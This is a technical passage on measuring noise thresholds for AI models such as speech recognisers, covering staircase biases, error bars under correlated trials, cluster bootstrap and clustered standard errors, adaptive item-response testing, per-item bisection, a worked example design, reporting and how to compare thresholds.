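At r = 1 the second answer always repeats the first, so the rule becomes one-down, one-up. A tester who still reports the result as the 70.7% point overstates the model's noise tolerance by up to 1.5 dB.

Fitting a curve to all the answers doesn't fully solve the problem, because the model gets a second trial on an item only if it got the first one right. The second trials therefore contain too many easy items. If r = 0.3, about 55% of the recorded answers would be right at a level where the model's real score is 50%. Using only the first answer to each item avoids this bias.

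The size of the shift also depends on how the correlation arises. Suppose every trial has a new item, but each answer tends to be right or wrong like the one before, even when the level has just changed. With a correlation of 0.3 between neighbouring trials, the staircase settles at about 69%, not 65.8%. Half of the pairs begin just after an error, although only about 30% of all answers are errors, so the first answer of a pair is right less often than usual. This offsets most of the shift.

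A one-up, one-down staircase is more robust to this dependence. Over a long run it must go up about as often as down, so about half the answers are right, however they depend on one another. If the psychometric function is symmetric and right answers cluster as much as errors do, the levels spread evenly around the 50% point, so the staircase still targets that point.

But the staircase does lose precision. A run of right answers carries the level too low and a run of errors carries it too high, so the average takes longer to settle. Suppose the correlation is 0.3 between neighbouring trials, 0.3² between trials two apart, and so on. For small steps, the variance of the average level grows by a factor of about (1 + 0.3)/(1 − 0.3) = 1.86. Thirty trials then give about the same precision as 16 independent ones, and with a slope of 0.15 per dB the standard error rises from 0.61 to 0.83 dB.

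Studies of people and animals also suggest that dependence affects thresholds less than error bars. Fründ, Wichmann and Macke (2014), in *Quantifying the effect of intertrial dependence on perceptual decisions*, found that even trained observers' answers depended strongly on previous trials, yet correcting for this hardly changed the threshold or slope. Of the 54 articles they checked from two journals' 2011 volumes, only one tested and corrected for such dependence. *Signal detection in animal psychoacoustics* simulated a ferret's hearing test with and without dependence between trials, and the average thresholds were 46.3 and 46.6 dB. These results concern the influence of one trial on the next and don't cover a model that sees the same few items throughout a test.

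### The slope can change too

In the ferret simulations, strong dependence made the psychometric function shallower. A drifting threshold has a similar effect. *The slope of the psychometric function and non-stationarity of thresholds* (2013) points out that combining sessions with different thresholds underestimates the slope within each session.

Differences between items flatten the curve in the same way. Suppose half of the items have thresholds 3 dB above the average and half 3 dB below, and each item's own curve has a slope of 0.15 per dB at its midpoint. The curve for the whole set then has a midpoint slope of 0.07 per dB. The tester has to divide an error in the overall score by this lower slope to convert it to decibels. Dividing by the slope for a single item would make the error bar about half as wide as it should be, even if the tester had already allowed for the design effect.

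### A very precise measurement of one item

Dependence is most extreme when a deterministic model repeatedly hears one item with one frozen noise sample. Only the level of the noise changes. Suppose the model gets the item right at −4 dB and above, and wrong at −6 dB and below. A one-up, one-down staircase that starts at 0 dB and uses 2 dB steps will produce these levels:

0, −2, −4, −6, −4, −6, −4, −6, …

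The staircase alternates between −4 and −6 dB for as long as the test continues. The first 20 reversals average −5 dB, with a standard deviation of about 1 dB. The usual formula divides this by √20 and gives a standard error of 0.23 dB. After 2,000 reversals the formula gives 0.02 dB. Smaller steps would also reduce the scatter, which here depends only on the step size.

All of these trials count as only one independent observation. The staircase has located the point at which one answer changes, to within 2 dB, but the result gives no information about other items or noise samples. For human listeners, word thresholds in the Arabic matrix test had a standard deviation of 3.0 dB before adjustment. If a model's items varied as much, the real standard error of its average threshold would be at least 3 dB, or 13 times the value after 20 reversals. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults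 with diabetes in primary care practices* describes the same limit in medical surveys, where measuring more than one patient in a practice would bring no benefit if all its patients were identical.

A two-down, one-up staircase would also alternate between the same two levels. The model gets the item right twice at −4 dB, so the staircase drops to −6 dB. The model gets the item wrong there, and the staircase returns to −4 dB. The average level is again −5 dB, not the level for 70.7% correct.

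### Resampling whole items

The bootstrap estimates an error bar by repeating the analysis on many artificial data sets drawn from the real one. An ordinary bootstrap draws individual trials, so it treats them as independent. The cluster bootstrap draws whole items. For a fixed-level test with 200 items, it works like this:

1. Draw 200 items at random from the original 200, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
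2. Keep all the trials of each drawn item, at every level.
3. Fit the psychometric function again and record the threshold.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The standard deviation of the recorded thresholds is the standard error.

Keeping each item's levels together matters because an item hard at −5 dB is probably also hard at −7 dB. The method assumes that the items are independent draws from the population of interest, but it needs no estimate of r and no assumption about how trials within an item depend on one another. If several sentences come from one talker, the tester may need to resample talkers instead.

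*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* notes that the cluster bootstrap gives error bars that are too narrow when there are few groups. For a simple average over five items, the standard error is about 11% too small, and a 95% interval should extend 2.8 standard errors on each side instead of the usual 1.96. Together, these errors make the interval about 37% too narrow. With only one item, every artificial data set is identical, so the error bar is zero.

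The bootstrap is also awkward for a single staircase. Removing one item would have changed all the later levels, so resampling individual items would produce data that does not look like a possible staircase. A tester who has run many separate staircases on different items can avoid this problem by resampling whole staircases.

### Fits that allow for extra scatter

Statisticians call scores overdispersed when they vary more than the binomial distribution allows. In *Painfree and accurate Bayesian estimation of psychometric functions for (potentially) overdispersed data*, Schütt, Harmeling and colleagues (2016) model this by adding one parameter, η, to the psychometric function. They group the trials at each level into a block, and each block's probability of success is a random draw from a beta distribution with mean p(x) and variance η²p(x)(1 − p(x)). The variance of a block's score is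 then 1 + (N − 1)η² times the binomial value, where N is the number of trials in the block. This factor is the design effect with r = η².

Schütt and colleagues tested the method on simulated observers. With η = 0.2 (r = 0.04), the 95% intervals contained the true threshold in roughly 92% to 97% of simulations. With η = 0.5 (r = 0.25), they contained it in only about 80% when each level had a block of trials, because the default settings favour small values of η. The researchers considered this an extreme case, and none of 489 real data sets from experiments on visual contrast had an η above 0.35.

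The method also helped when the observer's threshold drifted or depended on the previous answer, although for some of these observers its intervals contained the true threshold only about 75% of the time. It did better than a standard binomial fit in every overdispersed case, especially in long tests, where the binomial intervals kept shrinking although the extra scatter remained. The University of Tübingen's *Psignifit* is free software for such fits.

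For an AI model, the result depends on whether the tester uses new items at each level. Suppose each level has ten new items with ten noise samples each, and r is 0.6 within an item. The design effect of 6.4 for a block of 100 trials corresponds to an η of about 0.23, close to that of the observer for whom the method worked well. But if the same ten items appear at every level, an unusually easy set raises all the scores together. The scores lie near a smooth curve, so the fit shows little extra scatter and η stays near zero. The error bar is too narrow because it doesn't reflect how much the threshold would change with ten other items.

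Schütt and colleagues warn about a related problem with natural images and advise testers not to pool images they expect to differ greatly in difficulty. Estimating η takes at least about ten blocks. Adaptive tests often have only one trial at a level, and a single trial gives no information about scatter within a block.

An earlier correction keeps the standard fit and widens its confidence intervals afterwards. In *Inference for psychometric functions in the presence of nonstationary behavior* (2011), Fründ, Haenel and Wichmann simulated observers who learned or whose performance fluctuated during the test. The standard intervals were too narrow, even with more trials. Their correction multiplies the interval's width by a factor based on how far the scores scatter around the fitted curve. For example, if the curve predicts 50% for a block of 20 trials, chance alone gives a standard deviation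 of 11 percentage points. Scores that typically miss the curve by 22 points would indicate that the observer's performance changed between blocks.

The adjustment worked almost equally well regardless of the number of trials or the type of change. But it relies on visible scatter, so it too would miss the effect of using the same unusual items at every level. The researchers also designed it for observers who change over time, which a model tested in separate calls does not do.

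### Giving each item its own threshold

A mixed-effects model describes the differences between items directly. In a simple version, the probability of a correct answer to item i at level x is

pᵢ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−4s(x − T − uᵢ)))

Here T is the average threshold and uᵢ is how far item i's threshold is above or below it. The fit treats the uᵢ as draws from a normal distribution and estimates its standard deviation, σ. If σ is 3 dB and the test has 200 items, the standard error of T can't fall below 3/√200 = 0.21 dB, even with unlimited noise samples.

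*Intuitive Logic Revisited*, a study of human reasoning, explains that researchers treat items as a random sample because they usually want to draw conclusions about all problems of a certain kind, not only the ones they used. *Investigating Visual Crowding of Objects in Complex Real-World Scenes* fitted a logistic psychometric function with separate variation for people and for pictures, because participants saw different versions of the scenes. A separate curve for each person would have mixed up that person's ability with the difficulty of the pictures they saw.

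A mixed-effects model can also correct the bias from the two-down, one-up staircase described above. The answers are independent again given both the level and the item, so the fit can account for the easier items in the second trials. The other methods here change only the error bar and do not correct a shifted threshold.

The correction works only if the formula is right. The simple version assumes that every item has the same slope and that thresholds follow a normal distribution, and it leaves out guess and lapse rates. If a model gets an item wrong even without noise, that item has no threshold, but the fit may assign it a very high one. Researchers can add separate slopes and lapse rates, but estimating them takes more data. No version can correct for a set of items that doesn't represent the material the tester cares about.

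### Clustered standard errors for model evaluations

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a method from the social sciences for tests of language models. For each group of related questions, the tester adds up the differences between the individual scores and the overall average, then squares the total. The clustered standard error is

SE = (1/n) × √(sum of the squared group totals)

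where n is the number of questions. Suppose the overall score is 50% and a model gets all ten noisy versions of one item right. Each differs from the average by 0.5, so the group total is 5 and its square is 25. Ten independent answers would contribute only 2.5 on average.

Miller applied the formula to real results from Anthropic's models on three tests. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each text, and MGSM contains the same mathematics questions in different languages. The last column here is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio:

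| Test | Questions | Groups | Clustered error / ordinary error | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |

DROP has the most questions, but RACE-H provides nearly three times as much independent evidence.

To estimate the threshold's error, the tester can calculate the clustered error of the score near 50% and divide it by the slope. If the same items appear at several levels, a curve fit needs a version of the formula that also accounts for the dependence between levels. *evalci* (2026) is a free software library that calculates clustered errors for repeated answers to the same question.

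The method assumes that the groups are independent, and like the cluster bootstrap, it underestimates the error when there are few groups. The usual 95% interval also assumes that the average score follows a normal distribution, which is a problem for small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points.

Miller also considers ways to reduce the error itself. Asking each question several times helps up to a point. If the questions' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, two answers per question reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds. For questions with a one-word answer, the tester can instead use the probability that the model assigns to the right word, which removes the randomness of sampling an answer without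 repeating the question.

Lowering the temperature to make the answers more stable can backfire. In one of Miller's examples, the success rates on true/false questions are spread evenly between one third and 100%. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more probable answer, so each rate becomes 0 or 100%. The rates now differ more from question to question, and the average score rises from 67% to 75%. In a noise test, a similar shift could change both the threshold and its error bar.

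To calculate clustered standard errors, the tester also has to know which questions belong together. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) tries to infer the groups by converting each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and treats the number of groups as unknown. It found dependence between prompts in widely used tests. But prompts with different meanings can share a source of error. For example, two recordings of unrelated sentences may both be hard for a speech recogniser because the same person speaks in them, and the text of the sentences wouldn't show this.

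## How should a noise threshold be measured on a model?

For most models, the tester should run every item at a fixed set of noise levels and fit a curve to the scores. Adaptive procedures need fewer trials, which matters with people because they tire and may remember a sentence they have already heard. A model can process the same sentence at ten noise levels in ten parallel calls, and no call affects the others.

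RichardWebster and colleagues had to limit each person to five trials per distortion, and they used each category only once per person so that nobody could learn it. By contrast, their networks classified about 9 million images.

Fixed levels suit parallel computing well. *Interactive spatial speech recognition maps* used simple recognisers as simulated listeners to predict 2,880 speech reception thresholds (SRTs) from grids with 3 dB steps. At three minutes per threshold, a person would need six days without a break. One desktop computer also took about six days, but no simulation depended on another, so with enough computers the whole set would take less than five minutes. A staircase of 30 trials needs 30 rounds even when many staircases run at once, because each trial has to wait for the previous answer.

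A grid also covers the parts of the curve that a staircase mostly skips. It measures accuracy without noise, the slope, and any range where the score rises as the noise increases.

Some researchers run staircases on networks, usually to imitate a human test. *Prediction of progressive lens performance from neural network simulations* (2021) simulated an eye test in which an image network had to identify the direction of the gap in a ring. An adaptive procedure chose the gap size for each of 30 trials, and the researchers repeated the run ten times to even out fluctuations. They could have tested the network on every gap size, but a staircase made sense because they wanted to reproduce a clinical test.

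### When trials are expensive

The case for a grid is weaker when each call is expensive, as it can be with AI agents, which use tools and take many steps to complete a task. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) puts the average cost of running one agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, at $350 to $500. Testing at nine noise levels would therefore cost $3,150 to $4,500 per agent. Time can also be a limit. She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, describe a 519-question test of a data-analysis agent that takes about three hours per run.

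Trials are also expensive if people have to mark the answers. Adaptive testing is one way to reduce that work. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers, describes another, in which a cheap automatic judge marks every answer and people check a small sample.

A grid grows quickly as more properties of the perturbation vary together. Five levels for each of eight properties make 390,625 combinations. *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation* (2022) addressed a problem of this size in human vision, where the visibility of a pattern depends on its contrast, size, orientation and five other properties. According to the paper, traditional methods can't handle more than three or four properties. Its adaptive method chooses each trial to gain information about the threshold across all eight.

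Not knowing the range in which the threshold lies is a weaker reason to use a staircase, because the tester can cover 80 dB with nine levels spaced 10 dB apart, then add levels near where the score crosses 50%. This two-round procedure is also adaptive, and all the trials within a round can run in parallel.

### How much adaptive testing saves with AI models

Most research on adaptive testing of AI models concerns the choice of questions, not noise levels. The methods usually rely on item response theory, a statistical approach from educational testing. In a common version, a model with ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

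P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. The formula has the same form as the psychometric function, with ability θ in place of the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), difficulty in place of the threshold, and a in place of 4s. The information an answer provides about θ is a²P(1 − P), which is greatest when P is 50%. After each answer, the procedure updates its estimate of θ and picks the unused question that would be most informative at that estimate.

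Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, tested this approach on six language models at many points during their training. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it used one fiftieth as many questions as random sampling, yet its scores were steadier and better predicted how the models would rank on a related test.

Three other studies compared the estimated score with the score on the full test. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, and stopped testing once the estimate of ability was precise enough. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) used past results from SWE-bench Verified. The third, by She and Lin, used 287 runs of their data-analysis agent.

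| Test | Questions asked adaptively | Average error in the score | Average error with random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 41 of 5,600 | 2.0 points | 2.4 points, with 100 questions |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25 of 500 | 3.2 points | 4.8 points, with 25 questions |
| Data-analysis agent | 200 of 519 | 1.0 points | 1.8 points, with 200 questions |

Adaptive testing uses far fewer questions than the full tests, but the reduction is smaller when compared with random sampling. On TruthfulQA, another of Li and colleagues' tests, 100 random questions gave a slightly smaller error in the score (2.1 points) than 48 adaptively chosen ones (2.3 points).

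The result also depends on the statistical model. She and Lin's best method allowed for several kinds of ability. A simpler method that assumed a single ability was no better than random sampling with 100 questions and clearly worse with 20. A fixed set of 200 questions, chosen to cover the range of difficulty, had an error of 1.4 points. The best adaptive method was more accurate, but She and Lin put fixed sets into regular use because the questions can run in parallel and every version of the agent gets the same ones.

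Choosing a subset in advance can also cut costs. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) used a selection method from software testing to pick 60 of 296 programming tasks. The cost of testing one model fell from $114 to $20, and the estimated success rate was within 0.8 percentage points of the rate on all 296 tasks.

To choose questions adaptively, a tester needs to know their difficulty beforehand. Hofmann and colleagues estimated it from data on 102 earlier models, and Li and colleagues from data on about 3,000. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) points out that such data may not exist for new tests or safety tests. For a noise test, the tester would need to know how difficult each item is in noise, which results from clean tests may predict poorly.

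Stopping rules are easier to transfer to noise tests. *Knowing When to Stop* offers one that needs no difficulty estimates. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) describes a way to rank several models by running more trials on close competitors and fewer on models that clearly differ. A tester who checks an ordinary 95% interval after every trial and stops as soon as it looks favourable will be wrong more than 5% of the time. Ling and colleagues therefore call for stopping rules that remain valid under repeated checking.

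### A threshold for each item

A tester can measure a separate threshold for each sentence with a model, which isn't possible with a single human listener. Testers working with people have to pool answers to estimate how hard an item is. For *FreeHear*, a test of spoken digits in babble, researchers combined data across listeners, repeat tests and loudspeaker positions to fit a curve for each digit. They still couldn't estimate the slope for a few digits and had to use the average slope of the others.

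For a deterministic model, the tester freezes one noise sample for each sentence and changes only its level. The tester then searches by bisection, starting with one SNR at which the model gets the sentence right and another at which it gets it wrong. At each step, the tester tries the midpoint and keeps the half of the range that contains the change from right to wrong.

In an invented example, a model gets a sentence right at −7.3 dB and above. The search starts with a range from −15 to +5 dB.

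| Call | SNR | Answer | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 dB | right | −15 to −5 dB |
| 2 | −10 dB | wrong | −10 to −5 dB |
| 3 | −7.5 dB | wrong | −7.5 to −5 dB |
| 4 | −6.25 dB | right | −7.5 to −6.25 dB |
| 5 | −6.88 dB | right | −7.5 to −6.88 dB |
| 6 | −7.19 dB | right | −7.5 to −7.19 dB |
| 7 | −7.34 dB | wrong | −7.34 to −7.19 dB |
| 8 | −7.27 dB | right | −7.34 to −7.27 dB |

Each call halves the range, so eight calls narrow a 20 dB range to 20/2⁸ = 0.08 dB. Two more calls check the ends of the original range. The calls for one sentence must run in sequence, but the tester can run the searches for all sentences in parallel.

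Suppose that once noise makes the model fail on a sentence, more noise never makes it succeed again. Each sentence then has a threshold, the lowest SNR at which the model gets it right, and the share of sentences right at a given SNR is the share with thresholds at or below it. The psychometric function is therefore the cumulative distribution of these thresholds, and the 50% threshold is their median. If four sentences have thresholds of −9.1, −7.8, −6.9 and −5.2 dB, and the model gets a fifth wrong even without noise, the median is −6.9 dB. The model gets three of the five right at that SNR and two just below it. The fifth sentence counts as having an infinitely high threshold, which makes the average infinite but not the median.

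The spread of the thresholds determines the slope. If they follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the slope at the midpoint is about 0.4/σ. For σ = 3 dB, that is 0.13 per dB.

Bisection locates each sentence's threshold very precisely, but the precision of the median threshold still depends on the number of sentences. The median's standard error is 1/(2s√n) for n sentences and a slope of s, or about 0.27 dB for 200 sentences with a slope of 0.13 per dB. A tester who already knew the median threshold could get the same precision with one trial per sentence at that level. Bisection needs more trials, but it works without a good first guess and shows which sentences are unusually vulnerable to noise.

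Each result is also specific to one noise sample. Repeating the search with a second sample shows how much of a sentence's threshold comes from the sentence and how much from the particular noise.

### Items that fail and then recover

Bisection can give a misleading threshold if a model fails on an item and then succeeds again in heavier noise. Suppose a model gets a sentence right at −4 dB and above, wrong between −4 and −9 dB, right again from −9 to −11 dB, and wrong below that. A search between −15 and +5 dB starts at −5 dB, where the model is wrong, and ends at −4 dB. A search between −20 and 0 dB starts at −10 dB, where the model is right, and ends at −11 dB. Changing the starting range has moved the measured threshold by 7 dB.

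Such recoveries do occur in average results. *Phoneme-Based Proactive Anti-Eavesdropping with Controlled Recording Privilege* (2024) studied noise that prevents recognisers from transcribing secret recordings. In one comparison, the noise was other speech by the same person, which the researchers tried to remove with software before transcription. Making this noise louder increased the recogniser's errors only until the SNR fell to about +1 dB with one interfering stream of speech, or −4.8 dB with three. Raising the noise further reduced the errors, probably because two streams are easier to separate when one is much louder. Similarly, in text, the language model performed better with two inserted letters than with one.

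Correct guesses can also look like recovery. On a four-option test, a model that has lost all the information may still get about a quarter of the items right. A different noise sample can also turn a wrong answer into a right one by chance, so this check needs frozen noise, meaning the same noise sample each time.

A coarse grid reveals many of the items that recover, meaning the model answers wrongly at one SNR and correctly at a lower one. The tester runs each sentence with its frozen noise sample every 3 dB. If the sentence shows no recovery, bisection can continue inside the 3 dB gap where the answer changes, and five more calls narrow the threshold to 0.1 dB. This grid can miss a recovery that spans less than 3 dB. If many items recover, the tester should report the share correct at each level instead of item thresholds, because that share remains meaningful even when items recover.

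### A worked design for a speech recogniser

Suppose an engineer wants to know how much steady background noise a recogniser tolerates in English. All the results in this example are invented.

The engineer collects 200 five-keyword sentences, each recorded by a different person. The choice of talkers matters. *Applicability and Normative Data for an Arabic Matrix Sentence Test* cites earlier research in which thresholds differed by up to 6 dB because some talkers were easier to understand than others. The noise is steady and speech-shaped. The engineer keeps the speech at one level, scales the noise and calculates the SNR only over the part of each recording that contains speech, because long silences before or after a sentence would lower its measured speech level.

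Every trial is a separate call with a new noise sample. The engineer fixes the software version, sets the language to English and the temperature to zero, and prevents text from carrying over between recordings.

A sentence counts as right if all five keywords appear in the transcript in the correct order. Before scoring, a program converts the transcript and the correct text to the same format, so that "ten" and "10" match and capital letters don't matter. De Oliveira and colleagues converted transcripts from both people and recognisers this way. Keyword scoring doesn't penalise invented words, so the engineer counts them separately.

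The first round uses each sentence once without noise and once at each of six widely spaced SNRs. The recogniser gets 35.5% right at −5 dB and 86% at 0 dB, so the 50% point lies between them. The second round covers the range from −6 to −1 dB in 1 dB steps, with three new noise samples per sentence at each level. It reuses the same sentences because the engineer has only 200 suitable recordings. With more recordings, it would be better to use these calls to test new sentences.

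| Round | SNR | Sentences right | Share right | Share on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no noise | 192 of 200 | 96.0% | 95.7% |
| 1 | +10 dB | 191 of 200 | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| 1 | +5 dB | 190 of 200 | 95.0% | 95.1% |
| 1 | 0 dB | 172 of 200 | 86.0% | 86.6% |
| 1 | −5 dB | 71 of 200 | 35.5% | 35.0% |
| 1 | −10 dB | 6 of 200 | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| 1 | −15 dB | 0 of 200 | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| 2 | −1 dB | 487 of 600 | 81.2% | 80.8% |
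| 2 | −2 dB | 428 of 600 | 71.3% | 72.4% |
| 2 | −3 dB | 371 of 600 | 61.8% | 61.2% |
| 2 | −4 dB | 291 of 600 | 48.5% | 48.1% |
| 2 | −5 dB | 205 of 600 | 34.2% | 35.0% |
| 2 | −6 dB | 146 of 600 | 24.3% | 23.7% |

The engineer fits a logistic psychometric function to both rounds together. The recogniser has to produce the words itself and gets nothing right at −15 dB, so the guess rate is set at zero. The lapse rate is free to vary because the recogniser makes errors even without noise. The fit gives a midpoint T of −4.0 dB, a slope s of 0.14 per dB and a lapse rate of 4.3%. Because of the lapses, the score at T is only about 48%. The 50% point is slightly higher:

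−4.02 + ln(0.5/(0.5 − 0.043)) / (4 × 0.14) = −3.9 dB

At that point the score rises by 13 percentage points per dB.

To estimate the error bar, the engineer resamples whole sentences, keeping all 25 trials of each, and repeats the fit 2,000 times. If the thresholds from these fits have a standard deviation of 0.19 dB, the 95% interval is −4.2 to −3.5 dB. Treating all 5,000 trials as independent would have given a standard error of only 0.07 dB.

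At three seconds per sentence, the whole test contains about four hours of speech. An adaptive test that used each sentence once, very close to the threshold, would need only 200 calls and could reach a standard error of about 0.26 dB. The grid uses 25 times as many calls and reduces the error by little more than a quarter. For a fast recogniser, the complete curve is worth the extra calls. If each call were an agent task costing a dollar, the adaptive test would be better for anyone who needed only the threshold.

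### What to report

Another tester needs enough detail to repeat the measurement and to judge whether it can be compared with others. For the invented recogniser, the report would contain at least this:

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Noise threshold and 95% interval | −3.9 dB SNR (−4.2 to −3.5 dB) |
| Slope at the threshold | 0.13 per dB |
| Accuracy without noise | 96% |
| Guess rate | 0, because the recogniser has no options to choose from |
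| Distinct items | 200 sentences from 200 talkers, with 25 trials each |
| Noise | steady speech-shaped noise, with a fresh sample for every trial |
| Decoding settings | software version, English, temperature zero, no text carried over |
| Scoring rule | all five keywords right, after converting the text to one format |

Readers need the slope to convert a difference in score into decibels. They also need the scoring rule, because it can change a threshold by more than the full width of its error bar. In *Development and evaluation of the Digit Triplet Test in Swahili language*, the average threshold was −10.3 dB when the researchers scored each digit separately and −8.9 dB when all three digits had to be right.

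For a language model, the decoding settings include the exact wording of the prompt. If another model marks the answers, the report should name that model and include the instructions it was given. Ling and colleagues advise keeping prompts, judges and the software around an agent the same when a shortened test replaces a full one, because changing any of them can alter the result.

An adaptive test also requires details of the starting level, the step rule, the stopping rule and how the threshold is calculated. Ling and colleagues also recommend keeping a complete log of the trials, since each model gets a different sequence of them. Another researcher can use the log to fit a different curve or check whether one model received easier items.

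## When can two thresholds be compared?

The best argument for comparing a machine's threshold with a person's is that clinical norms help people interpret the machine's result. A recogniser's word error rate of 12% in noise means little to someone who doesn't know the recordings. If the same recogniser has an SNR loss of 5 dB on QuickSIN, an audiologist knows that it does about as well as a person with mild hearing loss. The National Academies' *Measuring Meaningful Outcomes for Adult Hearing Health Interventions* (2025) lists samples for QuickSIN and the similar Words-in-Noise test that range from six adults to 5,808 patients of one clinic, aged 18 to 101. Patients of a hearing clinic are not typical of the public, but a sample that large lets us rank a recogniser's score against a wide range of human hearing.

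Unlike a difference in error rates, a difference in thresholds can also be converted into a ratio of distances. In the open air, the level of a voice rises by about 6 dB each time the distance to the talker halves. If one recogniser's threshold is 6 dB higher than another's, its microphone has to be half as far from the talker to reach the same 50% score, as long as the noise at the microphone stays the same.

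Audiologists have worked to make thresholds comparable across tests. *Recommendations for multilingual speech tests* (2015) gives guidelines for digit-triplet and matrix tests that clinics can use and interpret the same way in every language. But even carefully matched tests can give a misleading ranking of systems whose curves have different shapes.

### When the slopes differ

Suppose model A has a threshold of −8 dB and a slope of 0.08 per dB, and model B has a threshold of −6 dB and a slope of 0.20 per dB. Neither guesses or lapses. These slopes are close to the lowest and highest averages that Stronks and colleagues measured when scoring words or digits. This table shows the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) that each model needs for a given score:

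| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −8.0 dB | −6.0 dB |
| 74% | −4.7 dB | −4.7 dB |
| 90% | −1.1 dB | −3.3 dB |
| 95% | +1.2 dB | −2.3 dB |
| 99% | +6.4 dB | −0.3 dB |

Model A's threshold is 2 dB lower than Model B's at 50% correct but 3.5 dB higher at 95%. Their curves cross at a signal-to-noise ratio of −4.7 dB, so A is more accurate in heavier noise and B in lighter noise.

Curves from real systems cross too. *The Talking Robot* (2026) compared ways for robots to exchange messages by sound. In one, a synthetic voice reads the message aloud and Whisper transcribes it. Another, GGWave, encodes the text as tones.

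| Characters wrong | −10 dB | −5 dB | 0 dB | 5 dB | 10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic voice and Whisper | 89.2% | 64.5% | 35.8% | 7.6% | 5.4% |
| GGWave | 100% | 100% | 28.3% | 12.1% | 0% |

By linear interpolation, the 50% point is about −2.5 dB for Whisper and −1.5 dB for GGWave. Because the tested levels are 5 dB apart, this 1 dB difference is too small to trust. At 10 dB, however, GGWave makes no errors while Whisper still gets one character in 19 wrong, and that difference matters more to anyone sending exact commands to a robot.

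The right target depends on how many errors the user can accept. Few people would keep a voice assistant that misunderstands half of their requests, so a 90% or 95% threshold describes its usefulness better than a 50% threshold. Hearing researchers sometimes use such high targets. *Automatic Estimation of Intelligibility Measure for Consonants in Speech* (2020), for example, uses SNR90, a 90% threshold for each recorded consonant.

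Higher targets need more trials. Even with a known slope, locating the threshold takes about 5.3 times as many trials at 95% correct as at 50%. Small changes in the lapse rate also affect thresholds at higher targets much more. The invented recogniser in the worked design above has a lapse rate of 4.3%, and its fitted curve reaches 95% at about +5 dB, but with a lapse rate of 5% the curve would never reach 95%.

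If the engineer knows how noisy the place of use will be, the simplest solution is to compare the systems' scores at that SNR. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) did this with models that judged whether spoken film reviews were positive or negative. On clean speech, Google's Gemini got 90.4% right and led a combination of Whisper and a text model by 2 points. In babble at 0 dB, Gemini fell to 80.2% and trailed by 5.6 points. A 50% threshold couldn't have revealed this reversal, because the task has only two possible answers.

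### Absolute and relative thresholds

A threshold at 50% correct is absolute, because every system has to reach the same score. A relative threshold is the noise level at which a system's score falls to half of its own clean score. Suppose two recognisers have curves that are equally steep before lapses flatten them (s = 0.15 per dB), but one makes far more errors without noise:

| | Clean score | Half of the clean score | 50% correct |
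|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 96% | −4.0 dB | −3.9 dB |
| Model D | 60% | −6.0 dB | −3.3 dB |

Model D tolerates 2 dB more noise by the relative threshold and about 0.5 dB less by the absolute one. The absolute threshold is the better guide to how well a system will work for a user. The relative threshold measures how much of a system's ability the noise removes, but it can make a weak model look more tolerant of noise than it is. If model D gets only the easiest sentences right without noise, and these are also the easiest to recognise in noise, its score will fall only at higher noise levels.

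Audiologists face the same choice. In *Discrimination loss vs. SRT*, Buhl, Kludt and colleagues (2025) analysed the records of 27,009 patients who had repeated single words in quiet. They describe a logistic curve scaled to the patient's maximum score, so its midpoint is at half of that maximum. But for patients with enough measurements, they read the speech reception threshold (SRT) at an absolute 50%. They also treat the maximum as a separate result, because making speech louder can't restore the words that a patient misses even at their best level. Buhl and colleagues report that German guidelines use word scores for one test and SRTs for others, while French guidelines relate all speech results to the SRT.

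Some models have no absolute threshold because their word accuracy is below 50% even without added noise. *Whisper-RIR-Mega* (2026), for example, reports a word error rate of 54.9% for the smallest Whisper model on clean recordings.

Multiple-choice tests cause trouble for the relative threshold too. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, tested models that answer questions about pictures, and also asked the questions without the pictures. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-4B on an easier and a harder test:

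| | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 88.4% | 31.5% |
| No picture | 40.2% | 24.4% |
| Half of the clean score | 44.2% | 15.8% |
| Midpoint between clean and no picture | 64.3% | 28.0% |

On MMMU-Pro, none of the nine main models scored above 42% with clean pictures, so none has an absolute 50% threshold. Half of the clean score doesn't work as a target either, because every model scores higher than that even without the picture.

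Saxena and colleagues divide each loss of accuracy by the amount of accuracy the picture adds. A value of 50% on this scale corresponds to the midpoint in the last row, which is the most sensible relative threshold when a model can answer some questions without the signal. The range must still be large enough for this threshold to be measurable. The test had 532 questions, so each score near 30% has a standard error of about 2 points, while Qwen3-VL-4B's range on MMMU-Pro is only 7 points.

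### Tests at different SNRs

An adaptive test keeps each listener near their own threshold, so two listeners usually hear the speech at different SNRs. Bernstein (2011), in *Controlling signal-to-noise ratio effects in the measurement of speech intelligibility*, warns that this can distort comparisons of any effect that depends on SNR.

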